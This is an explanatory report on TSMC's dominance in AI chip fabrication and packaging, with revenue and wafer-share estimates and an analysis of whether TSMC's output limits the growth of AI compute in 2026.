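# TSMC's share of AI chip manufacturing and the concentration of AI compute supply

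## Which AI chips does TSMC make, and how large is its share?

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, meaning a company that makes chips other companies have designed. It makes the processors for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI accelerators, which are data-centre chips built to train or run AI models. None of the four owns a factory that could produce an accelerator. TSMC also does most of the packaging, which joins a processor to its memory.

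TSMC's share is harder to determine because the cited figures, usually 90% and sometimes 92%, measure different things. Some describe factory capacity, packaging, or AI chips, and others describe Taiwan as a whole rather than TSMC.

### From design to server

Nvidia designs its Rubin GPU, a new accelerator for 2026, and sends the layouts to TSMC, at first for qualification and initial production runs, according to TechSpot's *Next-gen Nvidia Rubin prototypes begin testing with leap to chiplet design*. Google and Amazon share this design work with outside firms. According to Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI hardware, Broadcom is Google's long-standing partner on the TPU (Tensor Processing Unit), and Amazon's Annapurna Labs develops its Trainium chips with support from companies such as Marvell and Alchip.

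TSMC starts with a wafer, a 300 mm disc of silicon, and builds up transistors and wiring one layer at a time. It deposits a film, projects a pattern onto it with light, and etches the pattern in. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Epoch AI estimates that a finished 3 nm wafer costs the customer around $20,000 and carries dozens of usable accelerator dies, the separate pieces of patterned silicon. Testing and cutting up the wafer takes one to four weeks. The fraction of dies that work, called the yield, is typically between 50% and 85% on advanced nodes. It falls as dies get larger because a larger die is more likely to contain a flaw.

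The working dies then enter TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate). TSMC places them on an interposer, a layer of very fine wiring, next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and mounts the assembly on a substrate that connects it to a circuit board. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Nvidia's Rubin combines two compute dies with up to 288 GB of HBM4, the newest HBM generation. If a package fails during this process, its working dies and memory are scrapped too.

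These losses multiply. Epoch AI works out the number of wafers a designer needs roughly as follows:

wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators per wafer before losses × die yield × packaging yield)

A foundry with better yields can sell more chips from the same factory. In a hypothetical example, a wafer with enough dies for 30 accelerators produces about 20 finished ones if 70% of the dies and 95% of the packages work. With the same packaging yield, it produces about 24 if 85% of the dies work and about 14 if 50% do.

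Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator ships about ten weeks (range 8 to 14) after its wafer is finished. About the last eight of those weeks run from the start of CoWoS through final assembly and testing. The wafer spends months in the chip factory before the ten weeks begin. Another Epoch AI analysis places die fabrication about 16 weeks before shipment, so these lags are approximate.

Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then mount the packages on boards and build the boards into servers and racks. Each Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs.

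### Process nodes, and why AI designers want new ones

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC's recent nodes are N5, N3 and N2, also called 5, 3 and 2 nm. The numbers once referred to a length on the chip, but are now best read as names for families of processes. TSMC counts its 4 nm variants in the 5 nm generation, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*, so Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which use a 4 nm variant, appear under 5 nm in TSMC's accounts.

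TSMC earns revenue from older nodes as well as new ones. In the second quarter of 2026, 5 nm accounted for 33% of its wafer revenue from all customers, 3 nm for 30% and 2 nm for 3% (TSMC, 2026). In the third quarter, 3 nm accounted for 33%, 5 nm for 28% and 2 nm for 8%, according to 黃 (2026), in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*. Nodes at 7 nm and below, which TSMC calls its advanced technologies, made up 79%. Their share for all of 2025 was 74%, as cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

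A newer node fits more transistors into a given area and usually uses less energy per operation. Density matters especially to AI chip designers because their dies are already as large as a lithography machine can expose in one shot, a maximum called the reticle limit. Nvidia describes Rubin's compute dies as reticle-limited. To add more transistors, a designer must move to a denser node or put more dies in the package. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's new six trillion transistor Vera Rubin superchip for AI* put the ceiling for one die on Nvidia's N5-derived node at a little over 100 billion transistors. Rubin has 336 billion, or about 168 billion per die if nearly all of them are on the two compute dies.

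AMD pushed both methods further with the MI455X, the first of its MI400 series listed here, which launched on 23 July 2026 with 320 billion transistors and 12 stacks of HBM4. Its eight compute dies use N2, while two dies for cache and data traffic use the older N3P, a variant of N3, according to Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly*. Four compute dies sit on top of each cache die, and TSMC's CoWoS-L, a version of CoWoS for packages with several large dies, connects the two halves to each other and to the memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*. The transistor count is 72% above the previous generation's. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* attributes much of that increase to N2, as well as better control of leakage, the current that escapes through transistors that are switched off.

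New nodes are expensive and often have problems at first. N3 began earning revenue in 2023, but its first variant, N3B, had poor yields and cost too much for the density it offered, according to the SemiAnalysis report *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). N3E, which needs far fewer EUV layers, was more widely adopted. The early customers, especially Apple, mostly made phone and PC chips, whose dies are much smaller than an accelerator's and so are less affected by defects. TSMC had several years of experience with N3 by the time most AI chip designers began using it.

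### How TSMC came to lead

This pattern partly explains TSMC's position. Since its founding in 1987, the company has made chips only for others, so a design firm can share its plans without giving them to a competitor. This is less true of Samsung and Intel, which also sell their own chips. Orders from many designers fill factories that no single designer could fill, and the volume gives TSMC's engineers more wafers on which to find and remove defects. Chiam and colleagues count only Samsung and Intel as competitors, and see TSMC as having a clear technology lead over both.

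AI chips also depend on TSMC for packaging. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on verifying international AI agreements, finds no current alternative to TSMC's CoWoS process at comparable scale or yield. On the October 2026 earnings call, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that the company was already producing packages five times the reticle limit in volume, with very good yields, and that he believed no other company could, as reported by 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*. Wei has an interest in saying so, but Epoch AI also estimates high yields, at 95–99% for CoWoS-S, the older version, and somewhat less for CoWoS-L. The newer process had yield problems with Blackwell until a mask change fixed them in late 2024.

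### The chips and their nodes

The table gives the TSMC node for the main accelerators of the past few years. The nodes for the chips that dominated 2025 come from Epoch AI, and those for most of the newer chips come from Chiam and colleagues. The information about the 6 nm die in AMD's MI350 comes from TweakTown's *AMD details Instinct MI350*.

| Designer | Accelerator | TSMC node |
|---|---|---|
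| Nvidia | Hopper | 4N (N5 family) |
| Nvidia | Blackwell | 4NP (N5 family) |
| Nvidia | Rubin | N3P |
| AMD | MI350 | N3P, with a 6 nm die |
| AMD | MI400 series (MI455X) | N2 compute dies, N3P cache dies |
| Google | TPU v6 | N5 family |
| Google | TPU v7 | N3E |
| Google | TPU v8 | N3 family |
| Amazon | Trainium2 | N5 family |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | N3P |
| Meta | MTIA (2026 generation) | N3 family |

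In seven of the eleven rows, at least part of the chip uses N3, and most of these chips reach volume production in 2026. AMD and Google moved to N3 first. Nvidia and Amazon follow this year with Rubin and Trainium3, as does Meta in much smaller numbers. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, cites supply-chain sources who say that Annapurna has recently obtained more 3 nm capacity as Amazon sends more AI designs to production. The chips around the accelerators are also moving to N3, including Nvidia's Vera processor, which sits beside Rubin in the rack and uses N3P, and several of the new networking chips.

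Chiam and colleagues expect Blackwell, which is made on the older N5 family, to outsell Rubin throughout 2026, so the older node remains important for now. But the new designs leave AI companies depending on one node from one manufacturer. Competition among designers does little to change that, because a buyer who switches from Nvidia to AMD or Google still gets a chip made by TSMC.

### How large is the share?

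The best-documented figure is TSMC's share of advanced manufacturing capacity. Epoch AI describes TSMC as having the vast majority of the world's capacity at 3 and 5 nm, and its model takes as an input a 90% share at 5 nm and below, with low and high cases of 85% and 95%. Epoch AI uses this share to estimate how many advanced wafers the world produces, because only TSMC's revenue is available by node. It divides TSMC's 3 nm revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025, $8.01 billion, by a price of $20,000 per wafer to get about 400,000 wafers, then divides by 0.9 to get a world total of about 445,000. The low and high shares would give totals of roughly 470,000 and 420,000.

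The 90% figure is a common analyst estimate, and Epoch AI warns that it may include 7 nm capacity, which is why the range here is 85–95%. Other sources offer less confirmation than they seem to. *How to Catch a GPU* states that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic, but it cites Epoch AI and a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues. The range looks reasonable, but it is an informed convention, and nobody has published a factory-by-factory count to support it.

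Every leading accelerator from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon uses TSMC silicon, as the table shows, so TSMC's share among those four companies is at or very near 100%. Its share of wafer capacity alone doesn't establish this, because accelerators took only about a tenth of the world's 3 and 5 nm wafers in 2025, and the tenth of capacity that TSMC does not own could have held nearly all of them. The exceptions are outside those four companies. Epoch AI's dataset omits Huawei, Cambricon, Tesla and Groq, among others, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) names Samsung alongside TSMC as a manufacturer of AI chips.

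Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced logic in AI chips worldwide, and that most of it came from 5 nm variants in perhaps two or three plants. The second estimate predates the move to N3, but it suggests that production may be more physically concentrated than company-level shares show.

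In packaging, too, the usual figure is about 90%. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, takes it from the market researcher TrendForce and converts it to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which antitrust authorities use to measure how concentrated a market is. The index is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares, ten equal firms score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. TSMC's 90% share of advanced packaging alone contributes 8,100. Akimitsu leaves out the smaller rivals, which would add at most 100. Cloud computing scores 1,410, HBM 4,174 and EUV lithography 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score: about seven for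 cloud computing, 2.4 for HBM and 1.2 for advanced packaging. Akimitsu gives no index for logic fabrication, but Epoch AI's range for TSMC's share of capacity would imply at least 7,225 to 9,025.

TSMC's packaging share depends on how the market is defined. CoWoS is TSMC's own process, so if the market includes only CoWoS, TSMC has a near-monopoly by definition, apart from work its partners take on. Including competing methods that join dies and memory in a similar way, such as Intel's, would lower the share.

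A high index also does not show how the dependence would cause harm. Akimitsu uses a standard result: a 1% rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by 1% times the input's share of that cost. Epoch AI puts the component cost of the four designers' accelerators at $52.1 billion in 2025, of which logic wafers and CoWoS made up $15.3 billion, or 29%. If TSMC raised its prices by 10%, component costs would therefore rise by about 3%. Designers could absorb that increase, but without the wafers they could not make accelerators at all.

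The 92% figure measures leading-edge logic fabrication by factory location, regardless of owner. Akimitsu lists it as "92% (Taiwan)" and cites a 2021 study by Khan and colleagues, so the number is at least five years old. TSMC has since begun advanced production in Arizona, and 张 reports that a second plant there should reach volume production in the third quarter of 2027. Production in Arizona raises TSMC's share of world capacity but lowers Taiwan's, so the two shares are not interchangeable.

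## How much of TSMC's revenue and output goes to AI?

AI accelerators accounted for somewhat less than a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and probably used between a tenth and a fifth of the world's 3 and 5 nm wafers. Both shares appear to have risen steeply in 2026. The revenue figure comes from TSMC, and the wafer figures are outside estimates.

### Two revenue figures

TSMC reports revenue by platform, the kind of product a chip goes into. AI accelerators are in the high-performance computing (HPC) platform, along with PC and server processors, networking chips and other computing chips. HPC accounted for 58% of TSMC's $122 billion revenue in 2025, according to the company's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). On the same call, Wei said AI accelerators made up a "high-teens percent" of revenue. If that means 17–19%, accelerators earned TSMC about $21–23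 billion, a little under a third of the $71 billion from HPC.

The table shows how the HPC share has changed. The second-quarter figures come from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and the third-quarter figures come from 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026). HPC revenue is total revenue multiplied by the HPC share.

| Period | Total revenue | HPC share | HPC revenue | Smartphone share |
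|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | $122bn | 58% | $71bn | 29% |
| Q4 2025 | $33.7bn | 55% | $18.5bn | 32% |
| Q2 2026 | $40.2bn | 66% | $26.5bn | 22% |
| Q3 2026 | $46.7bn | 68% | $31.8bn | 21% |

Between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's quarterly HPC revenue and its total quarterly revenue both rose by about $13 billion, so HPC accounts for essentially all of the company's recent growth.

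Chips other than accelerators also contributed to that growth. In July 2026 Wei said that agentic AI, in which models carry out tasks in many steps, was making CPUs prominent again in AI data centres, and described this demand as "in addition to AI accelerators". In October he also mentioned growing demand for networking chips, as 张 reports. A data-centre operator would count those chips as AI spending, but TSMC's accelerator figure excludes server CPUs, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026). The high-teens figure is therefore a minimum for the share of 2025 revenue that came from AI data centres. The HPC share is a loose maximum, since it includes ordinary PCs and servers.

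### TSMC's growth forecasts

TSMC also forecasts the compound annual growth rate (CAGR) of accelerator revenue from 2024 to 2029, which is the constant yearly rate that would produce the total change. Its earlier forecast was in the mid-40s percent. In October 2025 Wei described growth as "a little bit better than that" (Webull, *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*), and in January 2026 TSMC raised the forecast to the mid-to-high 50s. Over five years, growth of 45% a year would multiply revenue by about 6.4, while 55–58% would multiply it by 9 to 10.

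TSMC has not published a new number since. In July an analyst asked for an update and asked whether the accelerator category now included CPUs for agentic AI. Wei answered only the question about growth, saying it was "stronger than what we said before", according to TSMC. In October he said the growth rate "probably will be higher". His clarification about server CPUs came on the same call, according to EconoTimes.

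In January, TSMC also forecast that its total revenue would grow by nearly 25% a year over the same five years, which would roughly triple it. If accelerator revenue and total revenue both grew at their forecast rates from 2025 levels, accelerators would rise to 40–50% of revenue by 2029.

Total revenue is well ahead of that path. It grew 36% in 2025, and TSMC now expects growth of about 44% in 2026, according to 张. Growth of about 16% a year from 2027 to 2029 would then be enough to reach the 25% average.

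These forecasts depend heavily on what customers tell TSMC about their plans. Wei joked in July that every customer tells him the truth, but that all the truths put together are not the truth. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand and checks the progress of customers' data centres to make sure that chips will not end up in inventory. Even with these checks, the forecasts still partly depend on the AI companies' ambitions.

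### How Epoch AI counts wafers

Revenue is a poor guide to factory output because it includes packaging, testing and other services as well as wafer sales. Epoch AI therefore estimates the number of wafers directly. Its model, described in *Methodology*, compares the world's wafer supply with the number of wafers that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon needed for their accelerators.

The revenue-based calculation described earlier gave a world supply of about 445,000 N3 wafers for the fourth quarter of 2025. The same calculation gives about 640,000 N5-family wafers for that quarter, using revenue of $10.08 billion and a price of $17,500 per wafer. Across all four quarters of 2025, the supply of N3 and N5-family wafers totaled about 3.8 million, of which 1.4 million were N3.

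Epoch AI estimates demand from the number of accelerators each designer produced. The companies report revenue only for whole business segments, so Epoch AI estimates unit sales from that revenue using estimated selling prices and an assumed mix of products. It then adds chips that had used wafers but not yet been sold. Nvidia, for example, held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Accountants value inventory at manufacturing cost, so Epoch AI divides the 70–80% it attributes to GPUs by the estimated cost of making each chip.

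Epoch AI checked its cost estimate against Nvidia's write-down of $1.9 billion of H20 GPUs, which Nvidia could no longer sell after US export restrictions in April 2025. At Epoch AI's estimated cost per chip, that sum corresponds to 600,000–700,000 chips, which agrees with independent reports of how many were affected.

Epoch AI then converts accelerators into wafers with the yield formula given earlier, and counts the wafers in the quarter they were finished. With a lag of ten weeks between a finished wafer and a shipped accelerator, about 77% of the wafers for one quarter's shipments were finished in the previous quarter and 23% in the same quarter.

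Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* uses a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws each input at random from a plausible range, calculates the shares, and repeats this 10,000 times. The estimate is the median result, and the uncertainty range is the middle 90% of results.

### The results for 2025

Epoch AI has published results from a shorter analysis and from the detailed model described above. The table's last two columns come from the detailed model.

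| Component | Four designers' share, shorter analysis | Four designers' share, detailed model | Nvidia's share | Four designers' spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 nm logic wafers | about 12% | about 10% | 7.4% | $7.0bn |
| CoWoS packaging | over 90% | about 87% | 58.5% | $8.3bn |
| HBM | over 90% | about 90% | 69.3% | $31.5bn |

The two logic figures, 12% in the shorter analysis and 10% in the detailed model, both come to roughly 400,000 wafers. The detailed model uses a total of 3.8 million wafers, but in the shorter analysis Epoch AI assumes a lag of 16 weeks, so it compares accelerators with the 3.2–3.5 million wafers produced from about September 2024 to August 2025.

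In 2024 the four designers used 7.1% of a supply of about 2.5 million wafers, or fewer than 180,000. Their use of advanced wafers therefore more than doubled in a year, but their share rose by only three percentage points because TSMC's output also grew.

Accelerators use a smaller share of advanced logic wafers than of CoWoS and HBM because phones and PCs also need large numbers of those wafers. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers in 2025 than all four accelerator designers combined. CoWoS and HBM have few large uses outside accelerators, which is partly why they, and not logic, seem to have limited accelerator production that year.

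### How far to trust the estimate

The best outside check on Epoch AI's supply estimates is SemiAnalysis's separate estimate of TSMC's N3 shipments for each quarter of 2025. SemiAnalysis's figures total 1.19 million wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 1.28 million. Epoch AI's figures are higher in every quarter, by 4% to 13%.

Epoch AI suggests that its estimate may differ from SemiAnalysis's because it assumes a fixed price of $20,000 per wafer. Dividing TSMC's N3 revenue by SemiAnalysis's wafer counts would give average prices of about $20,800 to $22,700. The top of that range is slightly above the highest price Epoch AI considers plausible, so price may not explain the whole difference, but the two estimates are close enough for most purposes.

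The demand-side checks mostly cover packaging and memory. Epoch AI estimates that AMD used 55,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, while JP Morgan estimates 52,000. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI estimates 81,000, close to Global Semi Research's figure. JP Morgan's figure is 96,000, but it counts everything made through Broadcom, which may include chips for other companies. These comparisons support the model's accelerator count more than its logic wafer count, which also depends on die sizes and yields that Epoch AI had to estimate.

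Several known gaps would make the logic share too low. The model leaves out Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Huawei and other designers, as well as the CPUs and networking chips that surround accelerators. It also has no inventory data for Google or Amazon, whose manufacturing partners hold their unfinished chips. TSMC's share of world capacity matters less, because changing it from 90% to 85% or 95% would move a 10% result by only about half a percentage point.

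TSMC's revenue provides a rough check on the estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' logic wafers cost $7.0 billion in 2025. Advanced packaging brought in slightly more than 10% of TSMC's revenue that year, or about $12–13 billion, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Together, the wafers and packaging come to $19–20 billion, or about 16% of revenue, just below the high-teens share that TSMC reported for accelerators. Using the shorter analysis could raise the wafer cost to about $8 billion and the total to around 17% of revenue.

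This agreement is partly a coincidence, because not all advanced packaging revenue comes from the four designers' accelerators. Epoch AI puts their spending on CoWoS at only $8.3 billion. Using that figure lowers the total to $15.3 billion, less than 13% of TSMC's revenue, and leaves $5–8 billion of accelerator revenue unexplained.

Some of the missing revenue probably came from designers that Epoch AI does not track, and some from packaging prices higher than it assumed. If all of that revenue had paid for logic wafers at about $18,000 each, accelerators would have used 700,000–800,000 wafers, or around a fifth of world supply. A fifth seems a reasonable upper limit, and Epoch AI's estimate of 10% seems near the lower limit.

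### Why estimates for 2026 are so much higher

In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues published a model with far larger shares for AI. They expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Smartphones and CPUs would take most of the rest in 2026, with phones alone taking about 437,000 wafers.

These shares do not contradict Epoch AI's 12%, because the two models measure different things:

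| | Epoch AI | Chiam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2025 | 2026 and 2027 |
| Nodes | N3 and N5 families | N3 only |
| Chips counted | Accelerators from four designers | All AI accelerators, host CPUs and networking chips |
| AI's share | about 12% | just under 60%, then 86% |

AI's share of output depends most on which nodes are counted. Phone and PC chips dominated N3 in 2025, but this year's new accelerators use it too, and Google's TPU production there is growing quickly. N3 accounted for little more than a third of the 3 and 5 nm wafers produced in 2025, so the same number of AI wafers makes up a larger share of N3 than of the two nodes combined.

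The share is higher still if it includes networking chips and the host CPUs that manage a server's accelerators. TSMC's Wei said in July that CPUs and accelerators use the same kind of leading-edge technology, and that the company works with customers to balance wafer supply between them.

Even so, the definitions do not explain the whole difference. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC was producing N3 wafers at a rate of 1.5–1.6 million a year. Just under 60% of that would be about 900,000 wafers, not counting Blackwell's N5-family wafers. That is more than twice the number Epoch AI attributes to accelerators across both node families in 2025. The forecast by Chiam and colleagues therefore requires AI's use of advanced wafers to more than double in a year. Epoch AI's figures show a similar increase between 2024 and 2025.

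TSMC's results since March are consistent with a steep rise. Wafer sales made up about 85% of its revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025. If that proportion has held, N3 revenue reached about $13 billion in the third quarter of 2026, over 60% more than three quarters earlier. Higher prices may explain part of the increase, and some of the wafers went into phones, so the increase is weak evidence for the 60% share specifically.

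In their 86% forecast for 2027, Chiam and colleagues expect many phone chips to move from N3 to N2, partly because their makers had planned to and partly because N3 is so scarce. That move would raise AI's share of N3 even if the number of AI wafers stayed the same. AI's share of a single node can therefore change much faster than its share of TSMC's total output.

The N3 forecast allows a rough estimate of AI's share of TSMC's total revenue in 2026. If AI chips took just under 60% of N3's wafer revenue in the second and third quarters, their N3 wafers alone brought in about 15–17% of total revenue. Blackwell's wafers and most of the advanced packaging would add to this. StatementDog reports that TSMC expected packaging to reach a low-teens percentage of revenue in 2026. With both included, AI's total share could be around 30%.

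This estimate includes CPUs and networking chips, so it is not directly comparable with the high-teens figure for 2025. But if accelerator revenue grew at only the 55–58% a year TSMC forecast in January, accelerators would make up 18–21% of revenue in 2026. The higher estimate fits better with Wei's October remark that growth will probably exceed the forecast.

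## Does TSMC's output limit the growth of AI compute?

TSMC's output does limit the growth of AI compute in 2026. The company cannot make as many 3 nm wafers as AI chip designers want to buy, and its packaging lines are also full. Memory is almost as scarce, so extra wafers alone would add less compute than the wafer shortage suggests. TSMC is spending heavily on new factories, but most of their output will arrive in 2028 and 2029.

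### The arithmetic of compute growth

Forecasts of AI compute rest on a simple identity:

new compute per year = wafers made × AI's share of them × performance per wafer

The growth rates of the three terms multiply. By the earlier estimates, the supply of 3 and 5 nm wafers grew about 1.5-fold between 2024 and 2025, and the four largest designers' share of it grew about 1.4-fold, so their wafer use grew about 2.1-fold. Better chips increase compute further. Wei said on TSMC's January call that performance had almost doubled or tripled with each step from Hopper to Blackwell to Rubin. The gain per wafer is smaller, because Blackwell and Rubin each contain two large compute dies and Hopper contains one.

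The identity describes only what the wafer supply would allow. Every accelerator also needs packaging, HBM and electricity, so the number that enters service is the smallest of four limits:

accelerators in service = min(wafer limit, packaging limit, memory limit, power limit)

Accelerator output can grow for a while without new factories if accelerators take a larger share of existing wafer production. If their share of all 3 and 5 nm wafers rose from 12% to 100%, their output could grow about eightfold, which would take three years if it doubled every year. Phones and PCs will still need some of these wafers, so the actual room for growth is smaller, but it was large in 2025.

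AI has much less room to grow on N3, the node that most new accelerators use. Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI's share of N3 output will rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. That increase in share allows only about 1.4-fold growth, which is six months of growth at a rate of doubling every year. Even taking every N3 wafer would allow only about 1.7-fold growth. After that, AI's use of N3 can grow only as fast as TSMC adds N3 capacity.

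### From packaging to wafers

Epoch AI infers from the four designers' shares of each input that packaging and memory, rather than wafers, were the main limits on production in 2025. A high share does not prove a shortage, since accelerators would account for most CoWoS demand even if capacity were plentiful. But it does mean designers could not get more packaging by outbidding phone makers, as they could with wafers, so any increase had to come from new packaging lines.

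TSMC added those lines quickly. Epoch AI uses industry estimates that put CoWoS capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers per month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 a year later, and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly a fivefold increase in two years. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from early 2026, Dylan Patel says that packaging is much simpler than making the chips. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, which published the report by Chiam and colleagues, so the two sources are not independent.

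By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered wafers the dominant bottleneck and described CoWoS as tight but easing. The accelerators had moved to N3 when TSMC had no spare cleanroom space, the filtered factory floor that holds chipmaking equipment. A foundry has to build more of that space before it can install more machines. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its N3 lines above nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and still fall short of demand for two years.

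According to Patel, Google asked TSMC for more TPU wafers after demand for its Gemini models jumped in late 2025, and TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% more for 2026. Google has had to fill some of its data centres with Nvidia GPUs instead. Patel pieced this together from supply-chain data and says it is partly conjecture.

In January, Wei said he had asked cloud companies whether a lack of electricity would hold them back. They replied that they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier, and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", according to TSMC. Wei agreed that wafers were the constraint and said power was not one yet.

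This evidence is second-hand and comes from customers who would benefit if TSMC built more. TSMC's own behaviour is more persuasive. The company does not normally expand a node that has reached its planned capacity, but it announced in April that it would make an exception for N3 (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

Packaging capacity has also stayed tighter than Chiam and colleagues suggested. In July Wei said that the shortage of packaging capacity "limits my customers' growth", according to TSMC. He welcomed competing packaging methods because they would let TSMC sell more wafers. He also said that the machines that test finished chips were in short supply. When an analyst suggested that demand for 3 nm and newer wafers was 30–50% above supply, Wei declined to give a number but called the gap "very big". In October, 郑 reports, he said that the gap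 was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests.

### Would more wafers be enough?

Phones are the most obvious source of extra N3 wafers, because high memory prices are hurting phone sales. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the phone industry's 2026 N3 wafers to accelerators would produce about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPU v7s.

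A quarter of the phone wafers is about 109,000, and Patel estimates that filling a gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Rubin GPUs takes about 55,000 N3 wafers. Forecasters often measure compute by the electric power it draws. The transfer would therefore support about 2 gigawatts, compared with the roughly 20 gigawatts that Patel expects the United States to add in 2026.

The extra accelerators would also need HBM, which Chiam and colleagues call the next major constraint. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and the ratio is heading towards four with HBM4. Newer accelerators also carry more of it, with 50% more in Rubin than in the original Blackwell. Ordinary memory has become so expensive that it can earn its makers at least as much as HBM, so they have little reason to switch production to HBM unless accelerator designers pay more.

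Weak sales of phones and PCs could free some memory too. If shipments of consumer devices fell by 25%, the memory released would equal nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand in bits. But HBM takes three times as much production capacity per bit, so the freed capacity could meet only about a quarter of that demand. Chiam and colleagues expect shipments to fall by 10–15%, and think that even a 10% fall would do little to ease the shortage. Memory is therefore almost as tight a limit as wafers, and it may already be the tighter one for a designer that has secured wafers but too little HBM.

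The case for power as the first limit is weaker for 2026. Patel says power and data centres were bottlenecks in earlier years, and that several cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, have had data-centre delays. But a data centre takes less than a year to build (Amazon has finished some in eight months), while a chip factory takes two to three years. According to 张, Wei said in October that TSMC had sent its own staff to check construction and power supply at US data centres, and that the reports so far were good. Individual sites can still run late while chips remain scarce overall.

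### When TSMC will add capacity

TSMC spent $29.8 billion on factories and equipment (its capital expenditure) in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. In January it budgeted $52–56 billion for 2026, and in July it raised that to $60–64 billion. It left the budget unchanged in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

TSMC spent $40.6 billion in the first three quarters. To meet its budget, it would have to spend another $19–23 billion in the fourth, well above the $15.7 billion it spent in its highest-spending quarter so far this year. Equipment supply may be an obstacle. In July the company foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion, but in October its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, acknowledged that the supply of tools was tight, as 张 reports.

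The midpoint of TSMC's 2026 budget range is about 50% above 2025 spending, but capacity will grow by less. Wei said in July that tool prices had risen, and an N2 production line costs substantially more than an N3 line with the same output. TSMC says 10% to 20% of the budget goes to packaging, testing, mask making and other items.

The delay between spending and output matters more than the amount spent. Wei said in January that the year's spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, and that TSMC was building for 2028 and 2029. The table gives the main dates as of October, from 张.

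| Node | Expansion | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| N3 | New factory in Tainan | First half of 2027 |
| N3 | Second factory in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
| N3 | Another new factory in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| N3 | Second factory in Japan | 2028 |
| N2 family | Annual capacity more than doubles | 2027 |
| A14, the successor to N2 | Volume production begins | 2028 |

Until the new factories open, TSMC is trying to get more wafers out of its existing lines and is converting N5 equipment to N3. Conversion helps designers who need N3, but it adds little to the combined capacity of the two because it reduces N5 capacity, which Blackwell still uses.

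N2 could ease some of the pressure sooner, as phone chips move to it and free N3 capacity for AI chips. In July an analyst cited capacity growth rates from a TSMC presentation: about 70% a year for the N2 family from 2026 to 2028, and about 25% a year for N3 and N5 together from 2022 to 2027. Wei replied that the numbers were now higher but did not give new ones.

### Did TSMC invest too little?

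Chiam and colleagues argue that TSMC was unprepared for the demand. The AI build-out began in late 2022, but TSMC's annual capital expenditure did not pass its previous peak until 2025.

On its January call, TSMC put its capital expenditure at $167 billion over the previous five years and $101 billion over the last three. That implies an average of $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022, but only about $30 billion in 2023 and 2024. Spending fell just as the AI boom began, and factories started in 2023 and 2024 would be adding output about now.

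Wei's defence is that overbuilding could be ruinous. He told analysts in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that investing $52–56 billion carelessly would be "a big disaster". He had spent months questioning cloud companies about their returns from AI and checking their finances, and was satisfied with what he found. But when asked whether the industry's good years would continue, he said he did not know. His July remark that customers' forecasts cannot all come true together also supports caution, because a foundry that built for every forecast would end up with idle factories.

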